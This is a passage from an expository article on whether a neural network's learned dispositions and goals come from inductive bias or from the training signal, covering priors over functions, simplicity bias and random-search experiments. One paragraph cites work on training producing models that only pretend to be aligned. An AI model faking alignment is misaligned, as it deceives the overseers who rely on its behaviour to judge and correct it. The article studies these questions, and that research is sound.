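# How much of a trained model's disposition comes from inductive bias rather than the training signal

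## What counts as training signal and what counts as inductive bias

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training starts with random weights, or with weights from earlier training, and changes them in small steps until the network's outputs match a set of labelled examples or earn a high reward. The steps usually follow some form of gradient descent, in which an algorithm called the optimizer repeatedly calculates which small change to the weights would reduce the error and makes that change.

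A trained network's behaviour on inputs that were not in its training depends partly on the examples and rewards it was trained with, and partly on the rest of the training procedure, such as the network's design and the choice of optimizer. AI safety researchers want to separate the two influences so that they can predict which goals an AI system will pursue in situations its training did not cover.

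Examples alone cannot determine what a function returns for inputs outside the data. Suppose a function takes one of n inputs and returns one of k outputs, and the data give its value on m of the inputs. Then exactly k^(n−m) functions agree with the data, and at each input outside the data they split evenly among the k possible outputs. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with arithmetic modulo 19, which keeps only the remainder after division by 19. Suppose a function returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. The natural rule, f(x) = x, returns 0 for 0, but f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) fits the three points just as well and returns 9. About 288 quintillion other functions also fit.

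In networks built for practical use, too, something other than the training data partly determines how a model behaves. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that models with equal accuracy on new data similar to what they were trained on often behave very differently in real-world settings, even when they have the same architecture and training data.

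### Definitions

A model's *disposition* is how it tends to behave across situations, including ones absent from training. A goal is one kind of disposition. If training rewards an agent for reaching a red cross, its disposition includes whether it later tends to head for red things or for crosses when no object is both.

The *training signal* of a stage of training is what that stage's data, labels and rewards favour or rule out. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learning process prefer one solution over another that fits the signal equally well. This second definition is close to the standard one, which *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) gives and traces to work by Mitchell in 1980.

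The definition compares models that fit the training data equally well in order to isolate the bias, but the bias also acts when the fit is unequal. Joe Carlsmith, whose report *Scheming AIs* (2023) asks whether training might produce models that only pretend to be aligned, notes that a strong enough bias can select a model that fits the data slightly worse, much as scientists sometimes keep a simpler theory that is somewhat less accurate. Carlsmith also separates two roles that a property such as simplicity can play. A simple goal might take up fewer parameters and leave more for earning reward, in which case training selects it because of the reward. Alternatively, the learning process might favour simple goals even when they earn no extra reward. Only the second is inductive bias as defined here, though people often conflate the two when they argue about simplicity.

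### Where inductive bias comes from

The most familiar source of inductive bias is the architecture, the arrangement of a network's units and connections. Battaglia and colleagues explain that a convolutional layer applies one small filter at every position in an image, which favours solutions that use local patterns and treat them alike wherever they occur. A recurrent layer applies the same step at each position in a sequence. A fully connected layer, in which every input can affect every output, has very little inductive bias.

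Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, show the effect of architecture more clearly because they held the task fixed. They trained networks to classify strings of parentheses, using data that fit two rules, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and the other requiring the parentheses to nest properly. On strings where the rules disagree, every LSTM (a recurrent network) behaved more in line with the nesting rule. Of 270 transformers, the architecture behind current language models, 66 followed the counting rule perfectly. Sixty-one of those had one layer, none had two and five had three. The number of attention heads per layer made no detectable difference.

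Parameterization, the way the weights combine to produce the function, is a separate source of inductive bias, since two networks can express the same functions through different arrangements of weights. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, collects the clearest cases. They concern linear networks, which can only compute linear functions, however deep they are. When gradient descent with vanishingly small steps trains these networks to separate two classes of points, the resulting boundaries can differ even if the data are identical. A fully connected network ends with the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest points. A diagonal network, where each input has its own chain of weights, tends towards boundaries that use few of the inputs, and a convolutional network tends towards boundaries that use few frequencies.

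Initialization is the choice of starting weights. In linear regression, Vardi explains, gradient descent ends at whichever perfect fit is closest to the starting weights. In deeper networks, the scale of these weights also matters. In certain diagonal networks, training from large weights to a fixed accuracy removes the bias towards solutions that use few inputs.

The optimizer affects which solution training reaches, as well as how fast training goes. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on three versions of a digit-recognition task in turn, starting from the same weights with each optimizer. Shampoo, an optimizer that takes account of how weights affect one another, produced more compact internal representations and less forgetting of the earlier tasks than two common alternatives did. This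 was a small experiment, meant as an illustration for a position paper. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that in financial forecasting, the choice of optimizer determined which of several near-optimal functions training reached, although their test errors were statistically indistinguishable. Explicit penalties also count as inductive bias, above all weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero.

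The effects of data order also count as inductive bias, because shuffling the examples doesn't change their content. Li and colleagues found that data order had about as much influence as the random starting weights.

The last source is inherited weights. A network initialized with weights from earlier training starts with whatever preferences that training left. These preferences are its *inherited prior*.

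### The Bayesian form

Probability theory gives the division between signal and bias an exact form. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, define P(f) as the probability that a network computes the function f when its weights come at random from the starting distribution, before any training. This is the *prior over functions*. If it gives more weight to functions with short descriptions, the network has a simplicity bias. For a training set S, let P(S given f) equal 1 if f matches every label and 0 if it misses any. Bayes' rule then gives

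P(f given S) = P(S given f) × P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. A function that misses a label drops to zero. Among the functions that fit, P(f given S) is proportional to P(f), so the prior alone ranks the survivors.

For comparing two functions f and g, the odds version is handier:

log [P(f given S) / P(g given S)] = log [P(f) / P(g)] + log [P(S given f) / P(S given g)].

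The first term on the right is the bias and the second is the signal. With logarithms to base 2, both are measured in bits. Ambiguous data, on which f and g give the same answers, have a likelihood ratio of 1 and add zero bits, however many examples there are. Conflicting data, on which the answers differ, shift the balance and can do so quickly. In a toy calculation, Carlsmith supposes a prior that favours one kind of goal by 2^100 to 1, or 100 bits. 100 steps of training would cancel this prior if each supplied one bit against it, but to do that the steps have to discriminate between the two kinds of goal.

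The odds version also covers solutions that fit imperfectly. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use a result from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that applies to neural networks. Compare a simple solution with a more accurate but more complex one after n examples. Up to smaller terms, the log odds in favour of the simple solution are

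(complexity gap) × log n − (gap in average error) × n.

The second term grows faster, so the more accurate solution is eventually favoured, though this may take many examples. If the complexity gap were 10 and the error gap 0.01, for instance, the simple solution would be favoured until about 9,100 examples (using natural logarithms). A training set can therefore be too small to select the intended behaviour, even if unlimited data of the same kind would select it.

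Gradient descent moves from a starting point, and some solutions are easier to reach than others, so it only approximates drawing weights at random and keeping those that fit the data. Mingard and colleagues therefore also define the probability that a given optimizer ends at f after training on S. In their experiments, this was close to the probability of getting f by random sampling, though the two differed in detail. An earlier paper, *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), rightly concludes that P(f) contains the whole inductive bias only to the extent that training behaves like Bayes' rule.

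### An example with three bits

A function that reads three bits and returns one has eight possible inputs, so there are 2^8 = 256 such functions. The training set labels six of the inputs, mapping 000, 001 and 010 to 0, and 101, 110 and 111 to 1. It omits 011 and 100, so 2^2 = 4 functions fit it. The prior weights below are invented for illustration.

| Function | Output on 011 | Output on 100 | Prior (invented) | After six labels | After adding 011 → 1 |
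|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first bit | 0 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Majority of the three bits | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| First bit AND at least one other | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 |
| First bit OR both others | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

The six labels eliminate 252 functions, which had a combined prior probability of 0.90. The remaining four fit the labels equally well, so "copy the first bit" has the highest posterior probability, 0.60, only because its prior was 0.06 of the remaining 0.10.

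A seventh label, 011 → 1, removes the most probable function and one other. Majority is now the most probable, and it is still twice as probable as the other remaining function because both fit the new label. The chance of a 1 on input 100 falls from 0.70 to 0.33, although no label covers that input. This drop depends on both the label and the prior. If the four functions had started out equally probable, the chance would have been 0.50 both before and after the label.

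If one label in ten were wrong, the seventh label would be less decisive. Its likelihood ratio in favour of majority over copying would be 0.9/0.1, or 9, so the odds would go from 1:3 to 3:1. The label would add 3.2 bits to the log odds, taking them from −1.6 to 1.6.

The case of equal starting weights is a small example of the *no-free-lunch* result. A learner with no preference among functions does no better than chance on inputs it has not seen. Ebtekar and colleagues add that experience cannot supply the first preference, because working out from past problems which bias succeeds is itself a learning problem and meets the same obstacle. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure that suits the biases of neural networks, so the theorems may restrict practice very little. The two positions are compatible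 because the theorems average over all possible functions, while real problems are a small and orderly selection of them. Any learner that generalizes has some inductive bias, so nobody can isolate a "pure" effect of the data by removing that bias.

### The whole pipeline and the single stage

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. In fine-tuning, it learns from a smaller set of examples or rewards that the developers chose to shape its conduct. Write S1 for the data of the first stage and S2 for those of the second. Applying Bayes' rule twice gives

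P(f given S1 and S2) ∝ P(S2 given f) × P(S1 given f) × P(f).

When we analyze the whole pipeline, both likelihoods are signal and only P(f) is bias. When we analyze fine-tuning alone, only P(S2 given f) is signal, and the other two factors together form the inherited prior. The same pretraining text therefore counts as signal in the first analysis and as a source of bias in the second. Two researchers can agree on every fact about a model, including where its values came from, and still disagree about whether bias or signal produced them, because one is analyzing the whole pipeline and the other a single stage.

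The product in the formula does not depend on the order of its factors, so an exact Bayesian learner would finish in the same place whichever stage came first, but in actual training the order matters. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, in one stage or in two with different objects, and then offered them pairs of objects in new mazes. Agents still favoured features of the first object after the second stage, even where the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, agents valued it more strongly and learned to value the new feature less. Reversing the stages could then change the final preferences considerably. The prior a model inherits in practice therefore depends on the order of its earlier training, and knowing the combined data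 is not enough to reconstruct it.

A fine-tuned network does not always inherit a preference from pretraining. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact solution for diagonal linear networks that are pretrained and then fine-tuned. Among the functions that fit the fine-tuning data, training selects the one with the lowest total penalty, and the penalty on using an input is generally smaller the more heavily pretraining relied on it. Under some settings of the starting weights, however, the penalty does not depend on pretraining. The exact result holds only for this very simple kind of network, though the same settings also affected how larger image classifiers and transformers generalized after fine-tuning.

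Pascanu and colleagues observe that someone fine-tuning a pretrained model can change the learning algorithm but generally not the architecture.

### Why no single percentage exists

The three-bit example shows one obstacle to assigning bias a fixed share of a model's disposition, such as 30 per cent. The prior determines every output when no inputs are labelled and none when all eight are. In between, its influence depends on which inputs have labels and which input one asks about.

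The more serious obstacle is that the influences interact. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained image classifiers while varying the scale of the random starting weights. Using plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples) with a low learning rate, meaning small steps, they got networks that all fitted more than 99.5 per cent of the training images. Yet test accuracy differed by 26.5 percentage points between the best and worst scales. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed the gap. With Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, the gap was 4.3 points, and under a well-tuned SGD recipe it was zero. So the starting scale matters by 26.5 points, 4.3 points or not at all, and each figure is correct for its procedure. (The tuned recipe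 changed several things at once, including the learning rate and the treatment of the images, so the zero cannot go to the credit of any one of them.)

Interactions between design choices can reverse a bias. In Li and colleagues' parentheses experiments, weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer transformers towards counting but two-layer transformers towards nesting. Any estimate of how much weight decay favours nesting therefore has to specify the depth.

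Inductive bias can still be quantified relative to a chosen baseline. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (2024) measures how much information a task requires from inductive bias, starting from the probability that a model which fits the training set also does well on the test set. In the six-label example, if majority is the correct rule, the task requires 2 bits when the four surviving functions start out equally likely and about 2.3 bits under the invented prior, which makes majority less likely. If copying the first bit is correct, the invented prior lowers the figure to about 0.7 bits. The measure is exact, but it depends on both the task and the starting distribution.

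Anyone running an experiment on the sources of disposition therefore has to state what they vary and what they hold fixed. Changing only the data measures an effect of the signal, while changing only the procedure measures an effect of the bias, specific to that amount of data and those other settings. Das and colleagues measured a 26.5-point effect of starting scale on one architecture under one recipe. Because every network in their comparison had the same architecture, the result does not show how much the architecture contributed.

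## Sampling random weights to find what an architecture prefers

One way to isolate the architecture's contribution is to leave out training. A network with random weights computes a function that no data have influenced. If repeated random draws of the weights produce some functions far more often than others, the difference must come from the architecture and the distribution the weights are drawn from. The frequencies estimate the prior over functions, P(f).

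Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, ran this experiment on a network that reads seven bits and returns one, with two hidden layers of 40 units each. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw every weight from a fixed distribution, such as a bell curve centred on zero.
2. Run the network on all 2^7 = 128 possible inputs and write down each output as 0 or 1. In a fixed order, the 128 outputs form a string that identifies the function.
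3. Repeat this millions or billions of times and count how often each string occurs.
4. Rank the strings by frequency and compare each frequency with a measure of the string's complexity.

A few functions came up very often in the ten billion draws. If all 2^128 possible strings (about 3.4 × 10^38) had been equally likely, the chance of even one repeat would have been below one in 10^18. The frequency of the function at rank r was close to 1/(88.7 × r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. This formula, a version of Zipf's law, has no adjustable parameters and predicts that the most common function makes up about 1.1 per cent of all draws. If it held down to the last rank, the probabilities would span about 39 orders of magnitude, though ten billion draws can reveal only the first ten or so. Changing the distribution of the weights made very little difference.

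The *parameter-function map* takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes with those weights. Many settings can produce the same function, which is why randomly sampled weights produce some functions far more often than others.

For a tiny network, one can work out the map from weights to functions by hand. A perceptron is a single unit that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and returns 1 if the sum is positive. Suppose it has two input bits, and both weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, symmetric around zero. In a quarter of draws both weights are negative, and the output is always 0. In another quarter both are positive, and the output is 1 for every input except 00, which is the function OR. The other half of the draws splits evenly among four functions, depending on which weight is positive and which is larger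 in size. So two functions have probability 1/4, four have 1/8, and the remaining ten functions of two bits have probability zero.

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* proves that, for a perceptron with n inputs and symmetric weights, the number of inputs that yield a 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1. The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and then draws their signs. All 2^n sign patterns are equally likely, and each yields a different count. With seven inputs, each count therefore has probability 1/128. Only the constant function 0 has a count of zero, so it gets the full 1/128, while seven functions share the 1/128 for a count of one and far more share the 1/128 for a count near 64. On average, then, a function that nearly always returns the same value is much more probable than one that returns 0 and 1 equally often.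 These functions are also fairly simple, since a list of their few exceptions describes them completely.

### Why common functions have short descriptions

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string, K, is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Valle Pérez and colleagues relate it to P(f) through a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a K̃(f) + b)

Here K̃(f) is a computable estimate of K(f). The constant a determines how fast the ceiling on P(f) falls as complexity rises, and b shifts the whole ceiling up or down (some papers write b with the opposite sign). Both depend on the network and the choice of estimate, but not on f. The constant a is roughly the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions the network can compute, divided by the highest complexity among them. For seven inputs and the most common complexity estimate, a is 128/179, or about 0.7,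 so ten more units of complexity lower the ceiling by a factor of about 130.

The bound follows from a coding argument. Someone who knows the architecture and the weight distribution could, in principle, compute P(f) for every function and assign shorter code words to more probable functions, so that f needs about log2(1/P(f)) bits. A description of the network plus the code word is a program for f. If the network has a short description, K(f) can therefore exceed log2(1/P(f)) only by a small constant, and rearranging gives the bound with a = 1. For example, a function that turns up once in a thousand draws has a description of about ten bits plus the constant.

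This argument implies that common functions must be simple, but a simple function can still be rare. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with five input bits. The function that returns 1 when the last two bits are equal has a very regular output string, 1001 repeated eight times, yet it never appeared in 100 million draws.

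The rigorous proof of the bound covers only the true K, and only for large enough values. The bound also doesn't explain why there is a bias, since a network that produced every function equally often would satisfy it too. The perceptron theorem does explain the bias for the simplest kind of network.

Nobody can compute K exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever stop. To confirm that a program is the shortest, one would have to rule out every shorter one, including those still running. Researchers therefore use proxies, most often *Lempel–Ziv complexity*. To compute it, an algorithm reads through the string, adds each new pattern to a dictionary and counts the entries. For 128-bit strings, the score is 7 if all the bits are the same, and otherwise 7 times the average count from reading the string forwards and backwards. Valle Pérez and colleagues found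 that all the high-probability functions had low scores. More probable functions also tended to have shorter minimal logical formulas and outputs that changed less when an input bit was flipped.

### Weakening the bias on purpose

A correlation between frequency and simplicity does not show that simplicity bias makes trained networks generalize, since some other property could be responsible. A better test would change the bias and measure the effect on generalization. This is difficult with ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, because the scale of the weights barely affects their P(f). *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) instead uses tanh units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. When the random weights are large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer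 until similar inputs produce unrelated outputs. In the limit of infinite width, depth and weight scale, every function becomes equally likely.

They built ten-layer networks for the same seven-bit problem and compared two standard deviations for the starting weights, 1 and 8. For target functions ranging from very simple to very complex, they trained networks from 1,000 random starts on 64 of the 128 inputs. They stopped training when the networks made no mistakes on these, then tested them on the other 64. They also included an unbiased learner, which picks at random from all 2^64 (about 1.8 × 10^19) functions that fit the training set.

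The unbiased learner got half of the test inputs wrong, the same as random guessing. On simple targets, the networks with width 1 generalized well, and those with width 8 made significantly more errors. On very complex targets, both did poorly. The function the width-1 networks found most often was typically simpler than the target, while the width-8 networks tended to find functions more complex than the target.

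The networks at width 8 fail even though their prior still has a strong simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions are so numerous that this is not enough. Roughly 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. The width-1 networks come close to this. If the probability falls slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), the total for each level grows as 2^(0.1K), so a level 100 bits higher is about 1,000 times as likely. A simplicity bias therefore has to reach a certain strength before it improves generalization much.

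A related experiment drew 10,000 samples at width 1 and 10,000 at width 8, all of which fitted the same 100 training examples perfectly. No solution at width 1 had a complexity above about 70, and none at width 8 had a complexity below about 70, so the two sets of functions barely overlapped.

Mingard and colleagues also combined the two influences to predict how complex the functions learned by trained networks would be. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m, so one with a 10 per cent error rate fits 64 examples about once in 850 attempts. They multiplied this likelihood, for the best few functions at each level of complexity, by the prior probability of that level. The result closely matched the complexities found in trained networks, which suggests that gradient descent roughly follows the prior in this setting.

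They saw similar effects in larger networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). Wider weight distributions and more layers made generalization worse. Corrupting a quarter or half of the training labels makes the target more complex, and on the digits this shrank the advantage of the more strongly biased networks.

The scale of the weights also determines where gradient descent starts and how training proceeds, which is a possible confound. Das and colleagues found that the effect of scale can vary with the training recipe, so scale might influence generalization through something other than the prior over functions.

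### Which components set the preferred complexity

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether the complexity of a network's starting function carries over to its trained function. They trained a simplicity-biased architecture from weights chosen to make it compute a complex function, but training did not lead to complex solutions. They conclude that the architecture shapes both functions, so the two resemble each other without one causing the other.

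Most of their experiments involved no training. They gave networks random weights and two numerical inputs, evaluated them on a grid of points, and displayed the outputs as a greyscale picture. A simple function looks like a smooth gradient and a complex one like static. They measured complexity by the frequencies of the waves that make up the picture, the order of the polynomials needed to reproduce it, and Lempel–Ziv compression. The three measures agreed closely.

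Teney and colleagues found that the *activation function*, the rule each unit applies to its weighted sum, mattered most. The table summarizes their results.

| Component | Complexity of the functions computed with random weights |
|---|---|
| ReLU activation functions | Low, whatever the depth and weight scale |
| Smooth relatives of ReLU, such as GELU | Low, rising slightly with depth and weight scale |
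| Tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions | Rises steeply with depth and weight scale |
| Layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread | No longer depends on weight scale |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Among the lowest, whatever the depth |
| Multiplying internal values together, as attention layers do | Higher |
| Number of units per layer | No effect |

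Only some neural network designs therefore have a simplicity bias. Teney and colleagues built a network whose weights directly set the strength of each frequency in its output. With random weights, the output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network like any other, but the network is practically useless because it isn't biased toward any frequency.

The preferences of untrained networks also helped predict what trained networks would learn. In one task the input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder when their sum was divided by 10, 7 or 4. Smaller divisors make the label alternate faster as the sum grows, so the target is more complex. ReLU networks could fit the training data perfectly in all three versions but generalized only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three after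 the researchers multiplied the input to each activation function by a well-chosen constant, which was larger for the more complex targets. Multiplying by a larger constant raises the preferred complexity without changing the size of the weights, so the objection about weight scale applies less to this method.

Teney and colleagues also tested a transformer, GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They gave it random weights and one random token (a word or piece of a word), then had it generate 100 more by always choosing the most likely next token. Across 1,000 such sequences, the text was much more compressible than random text would be. Replacing the standard GELU activation function with ReLU made the text even more compressible, while tanh and sine made it less so. The components thus have much the same effects in a transformer, though a preference for repetitive token sequences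 is very different from a preference among the behaviours of a trained assistant.

### Tasks on which the simplicity bias hurts

If architectures can favour different levels of complexity, low complexity need not be best for every task. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for better choices by using an algorithm to design the activation function. They represented the function as about 50 points joined by straight lines, which can take almost any shape. An inner loop trained a network with the current activation function, using new starting weights each time, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve performance on held-out data.

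For image classification, the search found almost nothing to improve. Starting from ReLU, it arrived at a curve very similar to GELU, which engineers already use widely. But when networks had to predict the class of the same images as a number (7 for a picture of a 7), the learned activation functions gave clearly better accuracy, and the networks that used them computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, where standard networks are often less accurate than decision trees, learned activation functions closed the gap. On 22 algorithmic tasks, such as addition with remainders, a single activation function learned from all of them averaged 61.5 per cent accuracy, against 19.9 per cent for ReLU.

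Teney and colleagues trained networks on images that each combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. Networks with ReLU relied on the digit and did no better than chance, 10 per cent, when only the photograph was informative. The researchers then learned one activation function on validation images where only the digit predicted the label, and another on images where only the photograph did. Each function steered new networks towards the corresponding half, although either half of the training images still predicted the label. But networks that trained for long enough came to rely mainly on the simpler features.

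In all these experiments, the activation function carries information from the held-out data. The comparisons with ReLU therefore show that a better bias exists for these tasks, but not that anyone could have picked it beforehand. Teney and colleagues say that predicting which architecture suits which dataset is an open problem.

Even within image classification, the best strength of simplicity bias varies. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, adjusted the bias in CLIP, a family of large models that match images with text. After fine-tuning, models with a stronger simplicity bias performed better on images unlike those in the fine-tuning data. Models that favoured more complex functions were more resistant to attacks that slightly alter an image to fool that particular model.

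### Simplicity depends on the language

Whether a function counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it, since a programming language could be designed with a one-symbol command for any given function. Changing the language alters K by at most a constant that is the same for all strings. This constant hardly matters for very long strings, but for 128-bit strings it can be larger than any difference in K between them. Mingard and colleagues discuss this problem in the 2023 version of their study. They also report a related argument by the philosopher Sven Neth about the computable proxies that researchers have to use in place of K. He argues that these proxies need not agree even as strings grow without limit.

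Solomonoff induction is an attempt at a universal standard of simplicity. It is an idealized method that predicts a sequence by considering every program that could produce it and giving more weight to shorter programs. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) examines its failure to meet two reasonable demands at once, that a predictor should eventually learn every computable pattern and that it should itself be computable. No predictor can meet both, by an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor, yet the predictor never learns it. The same argument applies to any neural network that we use as a predictor, together with its training algorithm, so every architecture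 fails to learn some patterns that a program can generate.

Supporters of the simplicity account have a good reply to part of this. Measuring P(f) doesn't require a description language, because the experiment only counts how often each function occurs. The choice of language matters only when researchers describe what the frequent functions have in common, and several familiar measures give similar answers to that question. Mingard and colleagues found the same contrast between weight widths of 1 and 8 using Lempel–Ziv complexity, the balance of zeros and ones, and the length of logical formulas. Listing the 128 inputs in a scrambled order would change the Lempel–Ziv scores, but they reply that a scrambled order takes many bits to specify.

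This supports the modest claim that common architectures favour functions that are simple by ordinary standards. It doesn't establish which measure of simplicity is correct, and different measures sometimes give different results. When Chang and colleagues smoothed the activation functions of one fine-tuned CLIP model, an earlier measure of its simplicity bias barely changed, staying between 0.31 and 0.32. Their own measure, which compares the model's sensitivity to coarse and fine detail in images, rose from 1.59 to 2.42.

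### Why the bias suits real data

Even if everyone agreed on a measure of simplicity, a bias towards simple functions would not by itself explain why networks predict well. The no-free-lunch result implies that networks that do well on simple targets must do worse than chance on others. Mingard and colleagues observed this with the parity function, which outputs whether the number of ones in the input is even. After training on 16 of the 32 possible five-bit inputs, networks predicted the rest less accurately than random guessing would. Most functions are complex, so a very slight disadvantage on each of them is enough to offset a large advantage on the few simple ones.

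The explanation therefore works only if the functions people want networks to learn are mostly simple. There is some independent evidence that they are. Mingard and colleagues cite estimates that MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, vary along only about 15 dimensions, and that CIFAR-10 images vary along about 35 of a possible 3,072. Given this premise, the experiments with weight width support the explanation that, when the target is simple, a strong enough simplicity bias leads to good generalization and a weaker one does not. Experiments on networks cannot explain why the world contains so many simple targets.

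Part of the match comes from how researchers chose the architectures. Teney and colleagues point out that researchers arrived at today's designs by trial and error, largely on image tasks, and kept the ones that worked. The architecture's bias therefore contains information from the data that earlier networks were trained on, even though none of that data appears in the current training set.

### From small input sets to goals

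Random sampling gives the most direct measurement of an architecture's inductive bias, but it works best for functions on very few inputs. Even with seven input bits, 100 million random draws of the weights can identify individual functions only if their probability is above roughly one in 100 million. There are 10^1000 ways to sort 1,000 images into ten classes, so for images researchers have to rely on approximations or on the overall distribution of complexity. Mingard and colleagues limit their explanation to why large networks generalize at all. They expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from further biases that the optimizer introduces.

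Goals are even harder to study with this method. We can't tell what an agent is trying to achieve from a list of outputs on 128 inputs, and random weights will almost never produce an agent competent enough to have a recognizable goal. Different functions can also serve the same goal, so a preference for functions with compressible outputs does not show whether training favours goals that are simple to state. A prior measured with random weights also leaves out everything a fine-tuned model inherits from pretraining.

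## Replacing gradient descent with random search

Random weights can also show how much the optimizer contributes, if we keep only those that fit a training set. The simplest method, *Guess and Check*, draws weights from the starting distribution and discards them if the network gets any training example wrong, repeating until a network gets them all right. It uses no gradients, so the outcome depends only on the data, the architecture and the distribution of the weights. In Bayesian terms, it samples a function f from the posterior P(f | S), where S is the training set.

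The experiment compares networks found by random search with networks that have the same architecture and training examples but were trained by gradient descent. If both do equally well on new data, the architecture supplies most of the bias that makes networks generalize. Any gap comes from the optimizer. The *volume hypothesis* predicts a small gap. It states that most of the weight space that fits the training data also generalizes well, so almost any method that finds a fit will probably find one that generalizes.

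Random search should generalize well when the target function is fairly probable under the prior and there are enough data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) gives the standard explanation. If the target has prior probability p, Guess and Check tries at most 1/p functions on average, because it stops when it draws the target, if not before. A function that is wrong on a tenth of inputs fits n examples with probability 0.9^n. If p is one in a million, the odds of accepting such a function rather than the target could be as high as 27 to 1 with 100 examples, but they are at most about 1 to 1,400 with 200.

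More data also makes the search slower. With two classes, a function chosen at random fits 32 examples about once in 4.3 billion attempts. With ten classes, it fits 30 examples once in 10^30. A network's prior changes these odds, but the number of attempts needed still grows exponentially with the number of examples, so researchers have either used tiny training sets or estimated what the search would find without running it.

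### Estimating the outcome for 10,000 examples

Mingard and colleagues took the second route in 2020. Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and learned to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 training images. They identified each trained network by the labels it gave to 100 test images, which can be labelled in about 1.3 × 10^30 ways. They trained the network a million times with SGD, starting from new random weights each time and stopping once it made no training errors. They then drew a million labellings from an approximation to the Bayesian posterior.

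The two samples shared 913 labellings, which made up 97.70 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the posterior draws. A few tens of labellings accounted for 90 per cent of each sample, and their frequencies in the two samples typically differed by less than a factor of ten. SGD did slightly worse than random sampling on this task, with an average test error of 1.88 per cent compared with 1.61 per cent for the posterior. On a small set of radar readings, the optimizer Adam did better than the posterior, with an error of 4.59 per cent compared with 5.41 per cent.

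Changes to the architecture also affected Adam and the posterior in the same way. Mingard and colleagues added max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image, to a network that classified clothing. The most accurate labelling then became more probable under both.

These results depend on several approximations. Mingard and colleagues approximated the posterior with a Gaussian process, which describes randomly weighted networks exactly only when their layers are infinitely wide. In the main comparison, they treated the class labels as numbers to predict, because this made the posterior easy to sample. With the more common loss function for classification, they needed a further approximation, and the agreement was looser. They also reduced every task to two classes. They mention that Wenzel and colleagues, who used a different method to approximate the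 posterior of finite networks, found larger differences from SGD.

The choice of test images also limits the result. Each network mislabels only about 2 per cent of them, and Mingard and colleagues found that some images were much harder than others, so the samples largely agree about which few images are hard. This agreement is good evidence that SGD follows the prior on inputs similar to the training data, but much weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of input, on which the same networks could still differ.

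### The dispute over Guess and Check

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020) proposed an early version of the volume hypothesis. It trained one image classifier with 11 gradient methods and two gradient-free methods. With every method, the classifier generalized far better than a linear model, which suggested that the choice of optimizer was not the main cause of good generalization. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), by Chiang, Ni and colleagues, then tested Guess and Check and another gradient-free search. On small training sets, it found test accuracy comparable to SGD's and concluded that the optimizer's bias was secondary.

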